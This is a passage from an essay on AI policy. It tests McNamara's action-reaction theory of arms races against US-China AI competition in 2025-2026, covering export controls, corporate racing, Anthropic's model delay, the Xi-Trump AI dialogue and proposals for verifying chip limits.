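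*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, includes several contributions on the same uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed is the problem, because companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that even very capable AI could disarm a nuclear power, which can hide, move or multiply its weapons. If he is right, the decisive advantage does not exist and each side has much less to react to. However, as Karl Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and McNamara's planners likewise did not need proof of a Soviet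 first-strike force before they acted.

Neither paper shows that such a race has begun. Katzke and Futerman wrote that most American politicians wanted a general lead in technology, not a crash programme, although in 2024 a congressional commission had recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that American talk of a race could goad it into starting, in which case the United States would have created the competitor it was trying to beat. They are predicting how China would react to what McNamara called a "realistically potential" action.

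### Pressure at home

Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the United States and China and the other between about five companies. He lists nine things that limit the pace of AI in the United States, including electricity, chips, engineers and public hostility to data centres, but not regulation.

The companies would be racing even if China had no AI industry. Ferguson cites forecasts that the largest technology firms will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. A 10 per cent return on $9 trillion would be $900 billion of profit a year, which he estimates would require $2.7 trillion of annual revenue. Companies that have committed to spending on that scale need customers for more and more AI.

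The pressure created by a product that works is also visible in AI. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations access so that they could repair their systems. Its rival OpenAI, which was not among them, quickly proposed its own approach. Ferguson regards Anthropic's programme as a threat to its competitors disguised as a precaution. His reading of the motive is speculative, but the rivalry is clear, and it complicates the comparison with McNamara because much of what looks like internal momentum from Beijing is action-reaction between American companies.

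The NonZero Newsletter reported that two former Biden administration officials, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, said the success of Mythos strengthened the case for a larger American lead. Their former colleague Chris McGuire called for tighter limits on chip exports to China. The strong performance of an American system, rather than a new Chinese weapon, led these experts to conclude that the United States needed to be further ahead. But their reasoning still relied on a rival, because Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

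Companies have also used China as an argument against regulation at home. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million in a year by June 2026. It argued that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Members of Congress make the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by outracing it rather than adopting European-style rules.

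Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This resembles Rhodes's account of threat inflation in the Cold War. But a company can believe a warning it profits from, and the money shows only that opponents of regulation expected the China argument to work.

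The industry also pushes in more than one direction. In May 2026 Anthropic called for an American lead of 12 to 24 months and for stronger export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, earns money when the government relaxes the controls, and Washington has allowed it to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take those sales as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Commercial pressure in the United States can thus speed up China's AI development directly, whereas American missile makers in 1967 did not sell to the Soviet Union.

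On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a six-page strategy for "military AI dominance", as quoted by the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies. One sentence begins "In the AI arms race" and requires systems whose parts the Pentagon can replace "at commercial velocity". Singh (2026) observes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memo offers no argument that such a race exists. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which supplies AI software to the Pentagon, wants the military to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. American companies' product launches would then set the timetable, rather than any estimate of Chinese forces. The deadline would also leave little time to ask how much deployment is prudent.

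### Who was reacting to whom

The dates of the two governments' announcements are weak evidence that one was reacting to the other. Stronger evidence would be a plan that changed after the rival's move, or an official who cited that move as the reason for a decision.

The export controls come closest to a real exchange of action and reaction. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, saying that China was using such chips for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. The controls were a response to Chinese military modernisation, but they tried to slow China instead of matching it. China then put more effort into making its own chips, though its ambition was already several years old. It had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes an October 2018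 speech in which President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". China did learn from the controls that depending on American suppliers was risky, and Soviet leaders had drawn a similar lesson from the Cuban missile crisis.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and within days OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Neither could have been a response to the other, because both had taken months to prepare. Stargate's backers spoke of American leadership in AI and of jobs. The reaction to DeepSeek came in Congress. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that had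 fed the fear of a missile gap. Schumer's speech is good evidence that a Chinese success alarmed American politicians, but not that it led anyone to build data centres.

In July 2025 both governments published AI plans, three days apart. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, promised to remove regulatory barriers. At its launch, President Donald Trump declared that "America is the country that started the AI race" (quoted in *Please Don't Win the AI Race*). Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan on 26 July at an annual conference in Shanghai and called for international cooperation on governing AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe this as "Beijing's response". The phrase is odd coming from Michaela Dodge, who had co-written the National Institute for Public Policy's attack on the action-reaction theory. Three days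 is too short to write a national plan, although Li may well have shaped his message with Washington in mind. If the plan was a response, it was a bid for influence over other countries and did not commit China to a larger AI programme.

The evidence is much better for the American half of the process than for the Chinese half. American officials constantly cite China as the reason for their decisions. On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order that would have let companies submit advanced models for government review before release. He told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit their models 30 days before release. If Trump's explanation is true, the United States gave up a mild restraint because of what a trailing rival might do, which fits McNamara's action-reaction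 model. But Politico, which Ferguson cites, attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. If Politico is right, the pressure was domestic and Trump used China to justify the delay.

Ferguson's account of China's reaction is mainly inference. He reasons that Xi, seeing Mythos and press reports of AI choosing targets in the war on Iran, might fear an American cyberattack and decide to act first. Ferguson says the reports probably overstated what AI had done but could still frighten China. He most fears a move against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. China would then have taken the means of competing in AI instead of building them. His best Chinese source is an article by Chen Yixin, the head of State Security, who called for research into the risks of "frontier technologies" and special protection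 for strategic assets. Ferguson reads this as a rational fear of the United States, but the words he quotes could also come from an official worried about accidents or criminals using AI.

The two governments have begun to talk about AI. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, and the leaders were due to continue the discussion in Shenzhen in November. Ferguson thinks China has more reason to negotiate than the Soviet Union had in the 1960s. Soviet leaders would not discuss limits until they had caught up, whereas China is behind and, in his view, exposed to an American attack until it catches up.

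## Objections, and whether restraint would be returned

Talks between Washington and Beijing can slow the competition only if each side is building partly because of the other. Many scholars doubt this is true of AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars reject the label "arms race" mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it has uses across the economy, so a country would want it even without a rival.

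### A technology that countries would build anyway

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre expected AI's largest benefits to come from productivity and health care, not weapons. In Richardson's equations, this means that g and h, which represent each country's own motives, are large. If the reaction terms are also small, an American slowdown would change China's plans very little.

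Scharre also tested whether military spending on AI amounted to an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which the military spending of rival countries grows abnormally fast because of the competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25. Scharre had only one estimate, which put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He concluded that there was no arms race.

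But a share of the budget in one year does not measure growth. If the $5 billion had grown by 25 per cent every year, it would have reached about $19 billion by 2026, still less than 3 per cent of the 2020 budget. A race in military AI could therefore go on for six years and hardly show in total defence spending. Private spending is now far larger. The forecasts Ferguson cites for the largest technology firms average at least $800 billion a year, more than the roughly $700 billion defence budget that Scharre used. Scharre thought that private money made "arms race" an even less suitable label, because most of it does not go into weapons. However, Wallace's definition excludes growth caused by domestic forces, so a test based on it could never detect mad momentum.

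Scharre's own history suggests that a general-purpose technology can also frighten a rival. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose only 7 per cent in Russia. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing and China had 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A Chinese planner who knows this history has reason to fear a foreign lead in AI even if no one has yet put AI in a weapon.

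Hatz found that scholars who reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole still accept that military AI could produce one. Scharre prefers to call the military competition a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. He quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if a rival let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate more to keep up, and both would have less control over a war. Automated trading has caused similar trouble in financial markets, but regulators there can halt trading.

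Scharre's best example of haste came from pressure inside one country and had little to do with a rival. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000, nearly a decade after the Cold War, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

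In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) raises another objection to the nuclear comparison, which is that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, whereas the heads of a few companies decide whether to release AI models that other people might use to harm millions. McNamara could hold the Minuteman force at 1,000 because the government bought the missiles. A president who wanted to answer Chinese restraint on AI would first have to persuade or compel American companies to hold back.

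Because AI is a general-purpose technology, the United States and China would both build a great deal of it even if they were not competing. But this objection to the action-reaction model does not rule out that competition makes them build it faster and test it less.

### A race with nothing to win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race had one, the Moon, but a country that leads in AI this year must keep leading. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary lead to conquer the other country or destroy its ability to do AI research, and that officials who want that should say so.

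They also argue that a lead in AI shrinks as competitors learn from the leader's models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. It revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1. Companies also train their models on the outputs of better ones. Anthropic has documented campaigns of this kind by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

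Arbel and Tokson do not mention McNamara, but he too thought that an arms race had gone beyond what security required. They do not dispute that the United States and China compete, but they deny that the AI race has a prize worth the risk. They describe a self-propelling race, in which each round of investment "provides fresh evidence that the competition is real and urgent". Their argument supports the action-reaction model, although their title sounds like a refutation of McNamara. In their account, unlike in the model, talk of a race can start one.

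The leaks do change how the process works. Soviet planners had to pay for every missile they added in response to an American one. If Arbel and Tokson are right, an American advance pushes Chinese AI forward even if nobody in Beijing is afraid of it, because Chinese companies can copy it. An American slowdown would then leave those companies less to copy, which would slow them somewhat whatever their government wanted. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asks whether the United States could therefore slow AI progress alone, since its author believes no other country can produce frontier (the most capable) models.

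That may be too hopeful. Arbel and Tokson concede that American and allied leads in stealth aircraft, and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories and practical know-how, which are hard to copy. AI depends on those chips, so China may copy part of the American lead only slowly. If China had its own chip industry, it would also have less need to copy anyone.

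The two authors' argument is weaker for AI that improves itself, because the leader might pull away faster than anyone could copy. They reply that research usually brings diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. Four months after their article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The faster pace gives officials in both capitals a reason to fear that a lead would last, though it does not prove that one would. In McNamara's theory, fear of what a rival might do is enough to start a reaction.

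### Opposed political aims

Dodge and Hochberg think that the United States and China compete because they want different world orders, and that AI is a means of getting them. They borrow the idea from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in the 1970s that arms races are about politics. They argue that China would exploit American restraint, because American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore one. China is also behind, so ignoring a rule that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and expertise and to develop AI "as quickly as possible".

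Dodge had made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in the 2021 study with Trachtenberg and Payne, and Harold Brown's remark that "when we cut, they build" is good evidence for it. For AI, Dodge and Hochberg cite Soviet violations of arms control treaties and German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but no Chinese decision that followed an American limit on AI.

Their theory also fits the American side poorly. By their own count, the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan mentions China only twice, and neither mention concerns China's political aims. They treat this omission as a failing of the plan, but it also makes it unlikely that those aims are driving America's main AI strategy.

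Opposed aims and action-reaction can also operate together. In Richardson's equations, hostility raises the grievance terms g and h, and each side's reaction to the other's arms is added to them. To show that restraint is useless, Dodge and Hochberg need to show that China would keep to its plans, or speed up, if the United States slowed down. The policy they recommend might strengthen the reaction, since China put more effort into making its own chips after the 2022 export controls.

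If a general slowdown would help China, as they say, then China has a reason to want one. The dispute is then whether the United States could check China's compliance. They think this is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and there is nothing for an inspector to count. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their article containing this passage. The point about software is sound, and several scholars in Hatz's review also make it. But the review also cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who concluded that verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware such as chips.

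Dodge and Hochberg want to stop China from buying restricted chips or renting them through cloud services, which the United States cannot do without tracking where the chips are and who uses them. This suggests that computing power is easier to monitor than they say. It does not prove that a treaty could work, because tracking sales is easier than inspecting data centres in a country that doesn't want inspectors.

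### American restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company "and country" was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not say whether the commercial or the international pressure was stronger.

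In his September essay, Amodei called for three steps to slow AI progress. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

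Amodei still wanted the United States to stay ahead. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for coordinating with China on safety while continuing export controls, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". China may see this as an invitation to help preserve an American lead. Hatz's review describes a precedent in the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. According to one study she reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, which is the same question McNamara would have asked about a heavy ABM system.

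The Trump administration, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, produced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators across the industry. Such evaluators may make a company more careful, but they don't limit how much AI it builds.

The clearest case of a company holding back came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial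 in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if China appeared determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

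### What China has said

Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026), he said the US and China "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more" on AI, and that AI must stay under human control. He also said the two countries should not "guard against each other", which sounds like a criticism of export controls.

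The visit produced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither mentions any limit on what the two countries may build. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a report on the summit, contrasted Xi's caution with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

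The incident channel could be useful in a crisis, when one government might mistake an accident for an attack, but it doesn't reduce either side's reasons to build. Xi's words are weak evidence about restraint, because China gave up nothing when he said them and his motive is unclear. He may be worried about losing control of AI, or he may want to slow a rival that is ahead, as Dodge and Hochberg believe.

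Some Chinese readers are suspicious in turn. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a pause proposed by Anthropic would require laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together, and the proposal was part of a company strategy that included defence work and public policy campaigning. If officials in Beijing share this suspicion, they may dismiss the next American offer to slow down as marketing.

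### What would count as a response

Anthropic's delay cannot show whether China would return American restraint. If China matched half of any American slowdown, a three-day delay would set Chinese developers back a day and a half, which nobody could detect in a gap of 6 to 12 months. The other American companies made no matching commitment, so the United States as a whole barely slowed down. Amodei also announced the delay after it had begun, without asking China for anything in return. The delay was also partly meant to make Anthropic's models harder to steal, which Beijing could easily see as protecting the American lead.

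Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports an earlier interruption, in which US government actions took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. But this concerned access to existing models, and 18 days was too short for Beijing to revise a national plan.

For a real test, the US government would have to impose a limit on all its leading AI companies, such as a cap on the computing power they use for AI research. The limit would have to be visible to China and last long enough for Chinese officials to change a budget. Observers could then compare China's spending, data-centre construction and chip orders with its earlier plans. These would be better evidence than the performance of Chinese models, which might improve more slowly only because there was less American work to copy. The United States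 would also have to leave its export controls unchanged during the test, because a chip shortage could look like restraint.

If China cut its plans and its officials cited the American limit as the reason, that would support McNamara's account of action and reaction. If China kept or expanded its plans, Dodge and Hochberg would have the evidence they now lack. American companies might also persuade Washington to lift the limit before China had time to respond, which would be closer to mad momentum.

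A year-long cap could use up the whole American lead, so no president is likely to impose one just to see whether China would do the same. The new dialogue offers a less risky test. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. The United States could offer to let Chinese inspectors count the chips in one large data centre if China allowed the same. China's acceptance would be better evidence than a statement about human control, because it would expose something China would rather hide. But it would show only that China was willing to be inspected, not that it would build less.
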